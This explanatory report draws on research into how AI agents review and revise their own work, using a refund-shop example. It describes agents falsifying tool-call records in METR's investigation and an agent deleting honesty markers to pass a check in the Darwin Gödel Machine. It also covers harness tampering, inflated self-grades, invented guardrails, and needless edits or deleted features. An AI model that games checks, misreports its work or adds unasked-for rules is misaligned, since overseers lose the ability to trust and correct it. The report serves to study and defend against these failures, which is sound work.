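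The transcripts weren't fully reliable either. The agents wrongly believed that someone would read their transcripts to check for cheating, and some learned to falsify the recorded results of their tool calls. METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the cases it found were small, obvious tests, but its search had missed some known examples, and a careful forgery would be harder to find. Postmortems usually check an agent's claims against its tool results, which is only safe when the agent can't alter the record.

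Readers can judge how complete the investigation's evidence is, though they can't judge Sol's interpretation of it in the same way. METR's first set of about 285 transcripts came from a search for signs of the intrusion, which could have left out agents that behaved differently. METR pointed out the gap, and OpenAI supplied a broader set of 1,196. To measure what was still missing, METR took 100 random messages that agents had sent one another and looked for the action that produced each one. It concluded that its transcripts covered well over 95% of the agents responsible for the relevant messages, weighted by activity, and a bit over 90% of the activity itself.

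### Disagreement about the cause

Better evidence can greatly change an explanation, as it did for the agents' motive. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would help them pass the test. After reading the transcripts, METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want information about how the automatic scorer worked. They had already found a way to produce the right answers, but believed the scorer would reject any answer they hadn't obtained as instructed.

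OpenAI hadn't set up any such check. The agents could have submitted their answers and received full marks. Their transcripts contain long discussions of a scorer that read transcripts, and an analyst with no other source could easily have reported that the scorer existed. Finding out that it didn't required knowing how OpenAI had configured the test.

A deeper question is why the agents were willing to do all this. Before the investigation, METR had argued that independent investigators should find out whether such behaviour can be traced to particular training runs, and whether a developer's planned changes would remove the cause. The investigation that METR and OpenAI agreed on covered neither question. According to The Decoder, METR thought a full investigation could take weeks or months.

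The published reports contain clues to the cause. According to OpenAI, the research model behind most of the attack had trained during a period when agents could exchange messages and reach the internet, which OpenAI had not intended. One researcher told METR that the agents had also learned in training to cooperate with other agents in certain cases. If training rewarded agents for getting help this way, a more secure test environment would block one way of acting on the habit without removing it. Outsiders can't yet check this explanation, because OpenAI removed some details of the model's training and use from METR's report.

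## Can a review do harm by changing what was sound?

A postmortem that blames the wrong step can lead an owner to repair a part that worked. A review can do similar harm even when nothing has failed. If the shop's reviewer rewrites a sound refund process, the unnecessary change harms customers. The right verdict would have been "no change", which agents often have trouble reaching.

### Bugs that someone had already fixed

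Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, gave agents 200 real bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, along with code that already contained the official fix. The agents should have left the program alone, though they could edit tests and documentation without penalty. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex and Gemini 3 Pro, made needless changes to the program in 35% to 65% of cases.

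The wording of the instruction made a large difference. The researchers tried four versions on two of the models.

| Instruction | Sonnet 4.6 left the program alone | GPT-5.4 mini left the program alone |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it, or report that it is gone and change nothing | 80.5% | 88.5% |

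Telling the agents to reproduce the bug first made no difference to Sonnet and made GPT-5.4 mini worse. Explicitly giving them the option to change nothing helped both. Sonnet recognised that the bug was already gone about 80% of the time with either instruction, but it was more likely to edit the program anyway without the option. Extra reasoning made no significant difference to GPT-5.4 mini. The agents seem to have edited working code largely because they thought the task required an edit.

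However, with the no-change option, both models left faulty code alone more often. In 150 further tasks, the code contained a weaker model's faulty fix and still needed work. Given only the bug report, Sonnet wrongly left the program unchanged in 71% of these tasks and GPT-5.4 mini in 77%. With the no-change option, those figures rose to 81% and 94%.

When allowed to change nothing, Sonnet left wrongly fixed programs alone about as often (81.3%) as correctly fixed ones (80.5%), so that choice was almost no evidence that the fix worked. The comparison is rough because one of the two sets contains only bugs that the weaker model had failed to fix, which are probably harder. The option did no visible harm when the original bug was still fully present. But it mostly made the agents less willing to act, and they still couldn't tell a good fix from a bad one.

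Newer models make needless edits too. Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, asked agents to review five correct sets of code changes and fix any problems the changes had introduced. Claude Sonnet 5.5 edited the code in all 25 runs. Claude Fable 5.1 edited it in 20 and deleted the new feature in the other five. Agents told instead to fix whatever an outside checker reported made no edits, because it reported nothing. Wynter's company sells the checker, and since the instructions differed, the result doesn't show that using the checker prevented needless edits.

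Both researchers counted needless edits but didn't measure how much damage those edits did. An edit of a few lines may do no damage. In both cases the request also implied that something was wrong, which makes a verdict of "no change" harder to reach than in a neutral review.

### A guard for a rule that nobody broke

Agents can also invent the fault themselves. In *Phantom Guardrails*, Wang, Chen and colleagues tested this in July 2026 with a simple board game, where they could be certain that nothing had gone wrong.

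A program generates games of four moves each (a move looks like "B2") and labels every move as legal or illegal. A model reads a log of twelve games, chooses from four guards, and gives a one-sentence reason. The guards are small checks that run around the game-playing agent. One of them blocks "special-rule" violations. It actually targets an illegal form of castling, a special move in chess, and the program that generates the games can't produce one. Another program checks the game records for this violation, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

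Five models each did 12 runs on each kind of log, for a total of 60 runs per kind. When the researchers inserted real castling violations, the models added the guard in all 60 runs. On legal games with no notable pattern, they never added it. On legal games where some players happened to repeat a square, they added it in 15 of the 60 runs. In one of these, glm-5.1 wrote that repeated moves broke "the special rule that a cell cannot be played twice". The game has no such rule, and those moves were all labelled legal in the log.

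Three conditions had to coincide before a model invented a violation in a single proposal:

- The log contained a pattern that resembled a familiar rule. Repeated squares, which matter in many board games, led to the guard in 13 of 60 runs when the researchers planted them deliberately. Moves along a column, along a diagonal or into the corners never did, in 180 runs.
- Nothing told the model that it knew all the rules. One added sentence, stating that the labels were complete and that there were no hidden rules, brought the count to 0 of 60.
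- The instructions assumed that failures had occurred. They described "failing games" and asked for guards that would remove the failures. With "logged games" and a request for whatever guards the games warranted, the count was again 0 of 60.

From the start, the models were allowed to choose no guards, so permission alone isn't always enough. The menu allowed an empty answer "when the failures do not warrant any", which still assumed there were failures.

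Most of the effect came from glm-5.1, which added the useless guard in 11 of its 12 runs. Qwen3.7-max added it in three runs, deepseek-v4-pro in one, and the other two models never did. Three models tested later added it twice in 36 runs. None of the eight models came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The overall rate of 25% is therefore a poor estimate for any particular model, and the experiment is more useful for showing which conditions lead a susceptible model to invent a fault.

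The useless guard also never blocked a legal move, so it only added some complexity. A similar guard could do harm in the refund shop. A reviewer might notice that several customers received two refunds in a week, assume that a rule forbids this, and block the second refund. If the policy allows both, the shop would then refuse to pay money it owes.

Needless changes are easy to overcount when the right answer is less certain than in this game. Wang and colleagues also ran a security version of the experiment, in which models seemed to add needless defences in 59 of 60 runs. But the supposedly harmless text contained real attack strings, so the defences had a purpose. After the researchers fixed that flaw and another, the rate of needless defences was 20% for harmless text with security words such as "password" and 15% for text without them. The difference was not significant.

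### Why the useless guard stays

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues let the models propose guards over four rounds. An automatic judge scored each guard by the share of games without a failure and accepted any that didn't lower the score. With legal games, the score was perfect before the first round. A guard that does nothing can't lower it, so the judge accepted the useless guard whenever a model proposed it.

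The loop could only add guards, so each one stayed. The number of runs with the useless guard rose from 1 of 60 after the first round to 11 after the fourth. Allowing deletions would not have solved this, because removing a useless guard doesn't improve the score either. Any removal would depend on the model's preference for a simpler system.

The instructions in this loop were neutral and each round's prompt showed the perfect score, but deepseek-v4-flash still added the guard in 5 of 12 runs. It had never done so when asked for a single proposal. Being asked in every round what to add may itself have pushed the model to add something. Removing the assumption of failure from the prompt was enough for single proposals, but it is not enough for a review that runs every night.

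A stricter judge accepted only proposals that raised the score. It rejected the useless guard when it was proposed alone, but accepted it in 2 of 60 runs, when a model proposed it together with guards that fixed real failures. Scoring each guard separately would have prevented this.

Requiring evidence worked best. The model had to name a game in which the guard would have prevented a failure, and a program checked that game's record. This requirement always kept out the useless guard and still let in the two useful ones in all 60 runs. The shop's owner has no program that can settle every case, but could still ask for the number of a refund that went wrong and the rule it broke, then check them against the full policy. A reviewer that invented a ban on second refunds couldn't point to a rule in the policy that supports it.

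Evidence of a failure doesn't show that the proposed change will fix it. *Harness-R1* (2026) trains a model to edit another agent's harness, then reruns that agent and keeps only the edits that improve its results. Without such reruns, strong models tend to write edits that look reasonable but sometimes make results worse. The shop needs evidence both that the failure occurred and that the change fixes it, and where results vary by chance, one successful rerun isn't enough.

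The evidence also has to be right. In a related task, Wang and colleagues gave models a list of how much each guard had contributed, and the models removed useless guards 94% of the time. When the list wrongly showed a useful guard as worthless, the models removed it 96% of the time.

### Lessons from bad luck

A real failure is not always a reason to change something, because good decisions sometimes turn out badly. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave students descriptions of medical decisions and gambles and their outcomes. The students understood that they had all the relevant information available to the decision maker, yet they rated the thinking as better when the outcome was good. This tendency to judge a decision by its result is called outcome bias. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated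 the first of the five 1988 studies with 692 people instead of the original 20 and found the same bias.

In October 2026, Nakayashiki tested whether something similar happens when agents write lessons for themselves. He created 256 synthetic worlds, each with two tools for a routine task such as exporting data. A log of at least 180 past runs per tool showed that one succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the other 50% to 70%. In the key condition, the previous run had used the better tool, which was a sound choice, but failed because of a temporary error.

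A model wrote a lesson from that run, using the instructions from *ReasoningBank*. A new session of the same model then received the log, the result of the previous run and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run. The new sessions chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, averaged over 11 endpoints (models as served by a particular provider). They did so 0.4% of the time when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson. The log was the same in both cases, and the lesson contained no new facts.

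Sensible advice could cause the mistake. In one world, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote that if one backup tool fails, the agent should immediately try the other. That makes sense within a single run, but in the next session the agent applied it to a new run and started with the worse tool. Based on the log, this raised the chance of failure from 15% to 46%. One more failure in the log would have lowered the better tool's success rate only from 84.7% to 84.4%.

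Not every switch to the worse tool was a clear error. In the half of the worlds where the log included a statement that failures were independent one-off events, the lesson's effect was about 4 percentage points. In the other half it was about 18 points, but a reader could reasonably suspect there that the better tool had just broken. The models also differed widely. Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39% of the time after reading such a lesson, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did.

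Lucky successes of the worse tool had almost no effect. The instructions may explain the difference. After a failure, they tell the writer to think about why the run failed and how to prevent it, which implies that something needs preventing, much as the board game's instructions did. Nakayashiki didn't test this explanation.

He did test another instruction, which asked the writer to say so if nothing about the task needed to change. The worse-tool rate fell from 11.6% to 3.1%, but the new instruction differed from the original in two ways. *ReasoningBank* has separate instructions for successes and failures, whereas the new version used the same neutral wording for both and added the no-change option. Either change, or both together, could have produced the improvement. Separating their effects would require two more tests, one with the option added to the ordinary failure instruction and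 one with the neutral wording alone.

A different addition, telling the writer to judge the decision by what the agent knew beforehand, lowered the rate to 7.5%. Neither remedy made much difference to Mistral Large 4. No tool in the experiment actually broke, so we also don't know whether either remedy would stop agents from learning about a real fault. That possibility is worth checking, given the coding agents that left faulty fixes alone.

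These worlds are much simpler than real work. The agent had a reliable log and one lesson, and had to choose between two tools without running either. The experiment shows that one unlucky result can affect the next decision, but not how often this happens in practice or what happens as errors accumulate in memory.

### Recording the evidence before the complaint

A complaint can distort a review in the same way as a bad outcome. If a customer wrongly insists that a refund was too small, the agent may discount its earlier calculation and change a correct amount. Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, calls this a false reversal. Bui uses "missed correction" for an agent's failure to fix a real fault after a valid complaint.

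Bui had agents write down their main claims, the evidence for each and their confidence before they read any feedback. In one test of code review, mistaken criticism led five Gemini models to reverse correct judgments in 9% to 28% of cases without this record, and in at most 0.2% with it. Writing the record after reading the criticism gave very little of that benefit. Telling agents to stand firm also reduced false reversals, but it made them reject valid corrections.

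Bui works at Google and tested only Google's models. In a small test on professional reports, the strongest of them, Gemini 4.0 Argon, did slightly worse with the record than without it, though the difference may come from a single case. The method is still easy to try. Each night, before it reads the day's complaints, the shop's reviewer could list what it has checked.

### Why the number of changes is a poor measure

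A good review changes faulty cases and leaves sound ones alone, so a fair test has to include both. The number of changes a reviewer proposes doesn't measure how well it does either. In the earlier calculation, the random reviewer flagged more than twice as many processes as the weak one but caught no more of the faulty ones.

Counting the faults that disappear can also mislead, because a reviewer can eliminate a fault by removing the feature it affects. The shop's reviewer, for example, could eliminate wrong refunds by stopping all refunds. Wynter planted faults in 25 other sets of code changes. Working without the checker, Fable 5.1 eliminated the faults in 80% of runs but properly repaired them in only 45%. In the other 35%, it removed the new feature.

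False alarms matter especially in a nightly review because most nights bring no new fault. Suppose a new fault appears on one night in 50 and the owner always repairs it the next day. Over 500 nights, the strong reviewer from the earlier calculation, which misses 5% of faults and raises false alarms on 10% of sound nights, would catch nine or ten of the ten faults. It would also propose needless changes on 49 of the 490 sound nights, about five for every real repair. A prompt that made the reviewer suspicious of everything, as the bug-finding prompt did with GPT-5.2-Codex, might catch the tenth fault, but if it also doubled the false alarm rate, the owner would have to reject 98 needless changes.

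## What happens when a system's own grades feed back into it?

The owner of the refund shop can reject a needless change before it takes effect. A wrong grade is easier to overlook, because many agents automatically store their grades in memory and rely on them later. Suppose the agent pays a final-sale refund because it never saw page two of the policy, then grades the run a success and stores it. When a similar request arrives, the agent retrieves that run, trusts it because of the grade, and pays again. It grades and stores the new run the same way. After a month, its memory might contain fifty final-sale refunds, all marked as successes.

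If the owner then repairs the loader, the agent will get the full policy along with fifty examples of ignoring it. Those examples could lead the agent to keep ignoring the policy even though the loader now works. A single misleading example can affect the next decision, and in this loop every decision adds another one.

### How much influence a lenient grade buys

*Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) defines the bias of a grade as the grade minus the true value of the run. If a failed run is worth 0 and the agent gives it 0.8, the bias is 0.8. Lenient grades do the most damage when the failed runs with the highest bias are also the ones the agent reuses most.

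Models often grade their own answers leniently. On factual questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 approved 31% of its own wrong answers, GPT-5.4 approved 41% and GPT-5.4-mini 54%. These miss rates can't be used to rank the models as graders, because the researchers didn't establish the correct answers in the same way for all three.

How much harm the grades do depends on how the agent chooses memories. In one common design, memories with higher grades are more likely to come up, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the agent favours them. A low temperature makes it pick almost only the best-graded memories. If correct memories have a grade of 1 and wrong ones a grade of b, then:

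share of influence held by wrong memories = W × e^(b/T) ÷ [W × e^(b/T) + R × e^(1/T)]

W is the number of wrong runs in memory, R is the number of correct ones, T is the temperature, and e is about 2.718. For example, a memory might hold 20 wrong runs and 80 correct ones, with a temperature of 0.5.

| | Weight of each wrong memory | Weight of each correct memory | Influence of wrong memories |
|---|---|---|---|
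| Honest grades (wrong runs get 0) | 1 | 7.39 | 3.3% |
| Inflated grades (wrong runs get 0.8) | 4.95 | 7.39 | 14.4% |

Inflated grades make the wrong memories more than four times as influential as honest grades do. If the agent ignored grades and picked memories at random, wrong ones would have 20% of the influence. Honest grades filter out most of that influence, and inflation undoes about two thirds of the filtering. Pass or fail grades can be worse, because a wrong run that passes gets the same grade as a correct one. If all 20 wrong runs pass, they have 20% of the influence at any temperature.

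According to the theorem behind this formula, inflation multiplies the influence of wrong memories by at most e^(b/T), which is 4.95 here. A lower temperature raises this limit but isn't necessarily more dangerous overall. At a temperature of 0.2, inflation makes the wrong memories fifty times as influential, but their share rises only from 0.2% to 8.4%. The example assumes that every wrong run gets an inflated grade, whereas the tested models approved between a third and just over half of their wrong answers.

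Other agents retrieve whichever past runs most resemble the new task, regardless of grade. The grade can still matter if the agent sees it alongside the run. Suppose an agent follows 60% of the examples marked successful and 20% of those marked failed. Marking a failed run as successful then makes the agent three times as likely to follow it, even though the agent retrieves it no more often.

### What a correction needs

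As with the patch reviewers' scores, rescaling all the grades wouldn't show which runs were wrong. A correction needs separate evidence about each run. Asadolahi and colleagues require that the checker's scores track the truth and that its errors not follow the bias in the original grades. They call this the error-independence assumption.

Researchers tested the correction on 300 answers that Claude Haiku 4.5 had written and graded. The model had approved 144 of them, but only 15 of those were right. Its grades had a correlation of 0.22 with the truth, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. After GPT-5.4 regraded the answers and the researchers lowered the grades it disagreed with, the correlation rose only to 0.32. The same correction with GPT-5.4-nano, the smallest model in that family, reduced the correlation to 0.06, and a panel of three judges did little better than one.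 A checker that looked up outside evidence raised it to 0.81.

GPT-5.4 tended to make errors on the same answers that Haiku had overrated, with a correlation of 0.31. The correlation was only 0.05 for the checker with outside evidence, but that checker had an unusual advantage because factual questions are easy to look up. The refund shop could similarly compare each refund with the complete policy file, opened without the faulty loader. Many judgements about refunds, though, have no such reference, such as whether a customer's photo shows real damage.

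A checker that shares some of the grader's bias can still be worth using, as the small gain from GPT-5.4 suggests. Asadolahi and colleagues describe error independence as a necessary condition, but their proof rules out a benefit only when the checker's error rises at least as fast as the grader's. If the agent overrates a failed run by 0.8 and the checker does too, replacing one grade with the other achieves nothing. If the checker overrates it by 0.4, the replacement halves the inflation.

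The checker doesn't have to find every wrong memory either. Lowering a flagged run's grade helps if the run was wrong and hurts if it was correct. If the two effects are equally large, the correction is worthwhile whenever more than half of the flagged runs are wrong.

### Self-graded memory compared with none

Asadolahi and colleagues also tested complete agents on BIRD, a benchmark of 1,534 questions that an agent answers by writing database queries. For each question, the agent retrieved the four most similar past questions, with its own grades attached, and used them to plan its query. It then graded and stored the result.

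A corrected version of the agent used the same prompts and memory, but a program lowered the grades of suspicious runs. The program flagged queries that crashed or returned nothing, and queries containing a name or other value that didn't appear in the question, since the agent might have copied it from an unrelated memory. The program didn't have access to the correct answers. It missed many bad queries, but 90% of the queries it flagged were wrong.

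| Agent | First run | Second run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 52.4% | 52.4% | 52.4% |
| Self-graded memory | 53.8% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Corrected memory | 55.7% | 58.1% | 56.9% |

Self-graded memory still beat no memory, by an average of only about 25 questions. The researchers don't report how much of that difference could be chance, but there is no sign that the lenient grades made memory harmful overall. *ReasoningBank*'s lessons also helped agents even though the judge was often wrong. The gain from correcting the grades is better established, because it was larger than chance would explain in both runs.

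The evidence that errors compound over time is weaker. On BIRD, the agent made mistakes on 32% of questions when none of its retrieved memories were wrong runs marked as correct, and on 61% when all of them were. Asadolahi and colleagues used these rates to model a loop in which bad memories cause more mistakes, and the lenient grader approves many of those mistakes, which become new bad memories. The model predicts that 28% of approved memories will be wrong without feedback. With feedback, the share rises to 39% in the next round, then to 43%, and settles at about 45%. The actual share was 42%, which seems to confirm the loop.

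However, the researchers' own figures allow a simpler explanation. The agent without memory got 47.6% of questions wrong. At the grader's approval rates in the experiment (76% for wrong answers and 90% for right ones), about 43% of that agent's approved answers would have been wrong with no feedback at all. The prediction of 28% is so low because it starts from the 32% error rate on questions where the agent retrieved no such memories. Those questions were probably easier, since an agent that fails on one kind of question will tend to have failed on similar ones before. The researchers found the same pattern within each of three difficulty levels, but those levels are too broad to rule this out.

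A lenient grader can fill a memory with bad examples, and correcting the grades can improve later work. It is still unproven that the memory gets steadily worse by itself. Testing that would require running two copies of an agent on the same questions, one with accurate grades in its memory and the other with inflated grades, and comparing their error rates over time.

### Edits that must pass an outside test

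A system can also revise itself without relying on its own grades. *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) lets a model edit the harness it runs in, but keeps the model and the benchmark's official tests fixed. The system groups failed runs by what failed the test and what the agent did to cause the failure. The same model then proposes several small edits, each aimed at one kind of failure. It sees evidence from one set of tasks, but never the runs from a second, held-out set.

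The system accepts an edit only if the number of passed tasks doesn't fall on either set and rises on at least one, so it rejects an edit that gains ten tasks on one set but loses one on the other. If no edit qualifies, the harness stays as it is. This no-change verdict is based on actual trials, but it shows only that none of the proposed edits helped.

Zhang and colleagues tried this with three open models on three benchmarks, and all nine final harnesses did better on both sets of tasks. The largest gain was for GLM-5 on AppWorld's simulated apps, from 44.4% to 85.0%. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B doubled its score on command-line tasks, from 18.0% to 36.7%. One new rule in its harness is to create a missing file immediately instead of continuing to explore.

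The acceptance rule explains part of this consistency, because it rejects any edit that lowers either score. The system also used the held-out tasks to choose between edits, so they aren't an untouched final test, and it may have kept some edits that were merely lucky. On software repair, GLM-5's held-out score rose from 48.5% to 50.0%, which is one more success in 66 attempts. The larger gains are much harder to explain by luck. Zhang and colleagues say that changes with higher stakes would need a stricter rule. In the refund shop, for example, an edit that skipped the identity check might pass every test of whether customers got their money.

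The value of an acceptance rule is less clear in a smaller experiment by Shah and Kathrotia, which compared tested edits with an unrestricted rewrite of the whole harness. On 40 new software problems, the model solved 16 with the tested edits and 17 with the rewrite, up from two with the original harness. But the rewrite used almost ten times as much text per task. A stronger model using the same two harnesses solved 15 problems with the tested edits and 12 with the rewrite. The rule rejected one edit that would have raised the score on the development tasks while lowering it on the validation tasks. But the tested edits also got about four times as many trial runs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rule.

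Some systems combine self-judgement with outside scores. In *Trace-to-Architecture* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5 diagnosed failures and edited the harnesses of other models. Before each trial, it wrote down which tasks should improve, which successful tasks must stay successful, and how to confirm that the edit was in use. It then decided, without review by a researcher, whether the results met those conditions. The task scores came from the simulated environments, so Opus could set the conditions too low but couldn't award the agent a better score. On separate test tasks, the final harnesses averaged 6 to 30 points more than the best alternative for each of three models. Self-judgement can evidently work when the judge has to reason from scores it doesn't produce.

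### When a system can reach its own checks

An outside test loses its value if the system can change what the test measures. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that repeatedly rewrites its own code and tries each new version on programming problems. The agent raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 20% to 50%. Its underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is now old, but the way the agent defeated a check is still instructive.

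Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by some of the system's developers, reports that the agent sometimes wrote a fake record of running a test instead of running it, and that this record stayed in the text it was working from, so it later treated its code as having passed. This is a small version of the refund agent's loop, with the agent relying on a false result that it had created.

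The developers then asked the system to solve this problem by improving a score for honest tool use. Whenever a tool really ran, the harness added markers to the record. If those markers appeared in the model's own writing, the model had been imitating a tool. One version of the agent made a partial but real improvement, which included removing invented results from its output, and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another scored a perfect 2 after two rounds of changes by deleting the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. Without markers to imitate, its fake results no longer triggered the check.

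The agent couldn't see the checking code, and a comment in its edit describes the change as a tidier way of recording tool calls, so this case alone doesn't prove that it meant to cheat. The developers found that such gaming was more frequent when the checking code was visible. But a system that keeps whatever scores highest will favour a broken check whether or not the agent intended to break it. People caught the problem by reading the record of code changes, which the score didn't affect.

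*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that harness tampering is worse than cheating on a single task because later versions inherit the altered code. If an edit weakens a check, later edits only have to pass the weakened version. Shah and Kathrotia cite that audit and other work in which agents loosened test conditions, suppressed error signals or edited scoring scripts that they had permission to change. They conclude that a harness that can edit itself must never control its own permissions, grading or logs.

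The system in *Harmony Harness* (2026) saves a copy of the tests and scoring files before each edit and restores them afterwards, so tampering can't last until the evaluation. The agent could still game the evaluation more subtly by writing the answers to known test problems into its harness, so the held-out problems have to stay outside its reach, as they do in this system.

Gaming can become less common as an agent improves itself. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (September 2026) compared three successive versions of an agent on a kind of programming task that hadn't been used to choose between them. It found that the first version gamed its score in 55% of 38 cases, a later one in 39% and the last in 32%. This is encouraging, but gaming remained common, and it isn't known which edits reduced it.

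A check can also change over time, since a better agent may need harder tests. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), the evaluators develop along with the agents, but a new evaluator replaces an old one only if it holds up when tested against an external reference. For the shop, that reference could be a set of past refunds that a person has checked against the full policy.

### Complacency in systems and people

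A review system is complacent if it keeps reporting that processes are sound while its ability to detect faults is low, falling or unmeasured. To check for this, its owner needs to know how often its reviews end in a no-change verdict and what share of known faults it detects.

The share of processes reported as sound can rise as the reviewer gets worse at detecting faults. Of the 1,000 processes in the earlier calculation, 300 are faulty. A reviewer with a miss rate of 20% and a false alarm rate of 2% passes 746 of them, and 8% of those are faulty. If its memory then fills up with faulty runs marked as successes and its miss rate rises to 65%, it passes 881, and 22% of those are faulty. The share reported as sound has risen from 75% to 88%, although nobody has repaired anything. An owner who sees only the verdicts can't distinguish this from real progress, which is why failing to measure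 detection also counts as complacency.

People who supervise automatic systems have a similar problem. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews studies showing that they tend to miss failures of a system that has worked reliably, especially when other tasks compete for their attention. Both experts and beginners do this, and practice alone doesn't prevent it.

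The sociologist Diane Vaughan found a slower process in her study of the 1986 *Challenger* disaster. Engineers had seen damage to the seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights. Because those flights returned safely, the engineers gradually accepted damage that the design didn't allow for. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. The shop's memory of fifty "successful" final-sale refunds similarly turns repeated violations into precedents.

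The shuttle comparison is limited because the engineers saw the damage and argued about it, while the shop's reviewer has never seen the rule that the refunds break. A model also doesn't get bored after thirty uneventful nights. If its weights and instructions stay the same, any change in its standards has to come from its memory, its harness or the cases it receives. Complacency caused by memory is therefore easier to test for in a model than in a person. The owner can give the reviewer the same known faults with and without its memory and compare how many it finds.

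Parasuraman and Manzey's findings apply more directly to the owner, who has other work to do and has read thirty consecutive reports that nothing needs to change.

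## How can a review be shown to detect faults?

The most direct way to learn whether a reviewer would report a fault is to plant one and see what the reviewer reports. An owner can't learn this from thirty clean reports in a row, because there may have been no faults to report. The operator of one agent system planted a fault to test a new check and discovered that 67 existing checks had been testing nothing for months.

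### Failures that the checks missed

That system is a personal assistant that Wu designed, operates and owns, and describes in *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026). It runs about 40 scheduled jobs, such as writing an evening digest, and sends the results by chat. By June 2026 it had 4,286 unit tests, which test small pieces of code, and 827 further checks that the system obeys its own rules. Between 9 April and 2 June it still had 22 silent failures, during which every automated indicator showed normal operation. They lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. A person reading the assistant's output discovered about 70% of them, sometimes only because a digest seemed shallow.

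The 67 checks tested nothing because of a naming mistake. The program that ran them looked for each check's code in one field of a settings file, but the code was in a field with a different name. The program found nothing, ran an empty piece of code, got no error and recorded a pass. Such a check is vacuous, meaning that it passes whatever the state of the system because it tests nothing. In an earlier incident, the summary program counted checks that failed but not checks that crashed, so it reported that every rule held when some checks hadn't finished.

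The 60-day failure involved backups to an external drive. Wu tested and rejected six explanations over several weeks. The cause was a macOS privacy rule that denied scheduled jobs access to the disk. The same rule blocked the diagnostic tools, which returned empty output, and the system recorded that output as "normal". Only the operating system's log showed the denials. The tools now record "denied" separately from "empty". A refund reviewer needs the same distinction, because a reviewer that can't open the complaints folder will otherwise report that there are no complaints.

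In the 13-hour failure, the assistant finished a task and wrote notes in a file called HEARTBEAT.md. The model treated it as an ordinary scratch file, but the software around it reserved that name. Any text in the file activated an instruction to reply with a fixed code word if nothing needed attention, and the chat gateway deleted that code word before sending a reply. The model answered every message with the code word, so the user received nothing. Each part worked as designed, but the user couldn't tell a report that all was well from a system that had stopped working.

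Other systems fail silently too. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) classified 53% of 36 verifiable public incidents involving AI as silent. That share depends partly on Bajaj's definition, which counts every failure of an evaluation system as silent, and public incidents aren't a random sample. Bajaj's distinction between two causes of silent failure is more useful than the percentage. Sometimes the available signals would reveal the fault, but nobody has set up a check that uses them. In other cases, no available signal differs from normal, so detecting the fault requires a new source of information. The shop's shortened policy is a fault of the first kind, because comparing page counts would reveal it.

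### The audit's score

Midway through the study, Wu examined how the system's checks had performed in the first 15 incidents.

| Finding | Incidents out of 15 |
|---|---|
| The existing checks could have prevented the incident | 0 |
| The existing checks could have given a partial warning | 2 |
| The cause was in a category that no check had ever covered | 12 |
| Guards added afterwards block that kind of failure, at least in part | 13 |

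The result of 0 out of 15 can't be used to estimate the checks' miss rate, because an incident entered the study only if it reached production while every indicator looked normal. The study therefore leaves out any fault that the checks caught in time, and they might have caught hundreds or none.

The 13 is better evidence that such checks can stop known faults from coming back. Repairing a fault in one place was often not enough. Two days after someone fixed a missing line of code in one program, an automatic tool introduced the same omission into eight others. When Wu turned a lesson into a scan of the entire codebase, that kind of fault did not recur in the records before the study ended, though for many lessons that was only weeks later. New silent failures kept appearing at a roughly constant rate, each in a different form.

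All of this evidence comes from one system with one human operator over eight weeks. Wu classified the failures with Claude, which had helped build the system, and no independent annotators repeated the work. The 70% figure is rough and may reflect an unusually attentive owner. The data also leave out failures that nobody has noticed yet, so the longest time a failure went unnoticed may be well over 60 days. Claude also co-wrote the postmortems and drafted the paper, so the study's causal explanations are themselves AI-written postmortems. Wu has published the postmortems and the code so that others can check the counts. These limits matter a great deal for the percentages but much less for the three cases, because a check that runs no code tests nothing, regardless of who reports it.

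### Planting faults on purpose

A seeded fault is one planted to test whether a review detects it. Wu requires this test for every new guard. The operators deliberately cause the violation that the guard is meant to catch, confirm that the guard reports it, and undo the change. The test exposed the 67 empty checks, as well as guards that searched the code for a phrase and found it in their own text.

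One seeded fault is enough to expose a vacuous check, but measuring a reviewer's miss rate takes many. The refund shop could do it as follows:

1. Someone other than the reviewer copies the refund system and plants one fault in the copy, such as an identity check that always passes.
2. That person runs old requests through the copy and confirms, using the full policy, that at least one refund comes out wrong.
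3. They repeat this with other faults, then shuffle the resulting records with records from unaltered copies.
4. The reviewer examines each set of records with its usual instructions, tools and memory, and without being told that it is a test.
5. They count a fault as caught only if the report identifies it. If the reviewer reports a fault in an unaltered copy, they look for it there before counting a false alarm, because the fault might be real.
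6. They erase the test from the reviewer's memory so that it can't learn the answers.

The unaltered copies measure the false alarm rate, and they should resemble the faulty ones in ways unrelated to the faults. Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* that much of the reported accuracy of agent-failure detectors comes from patterns that can be detected without a model, such as failing runs being longer. If the seeded faults in the shop's test made the records longer, a reviewer could score well by flagging long records and still miss any fault that left the length unchanged.

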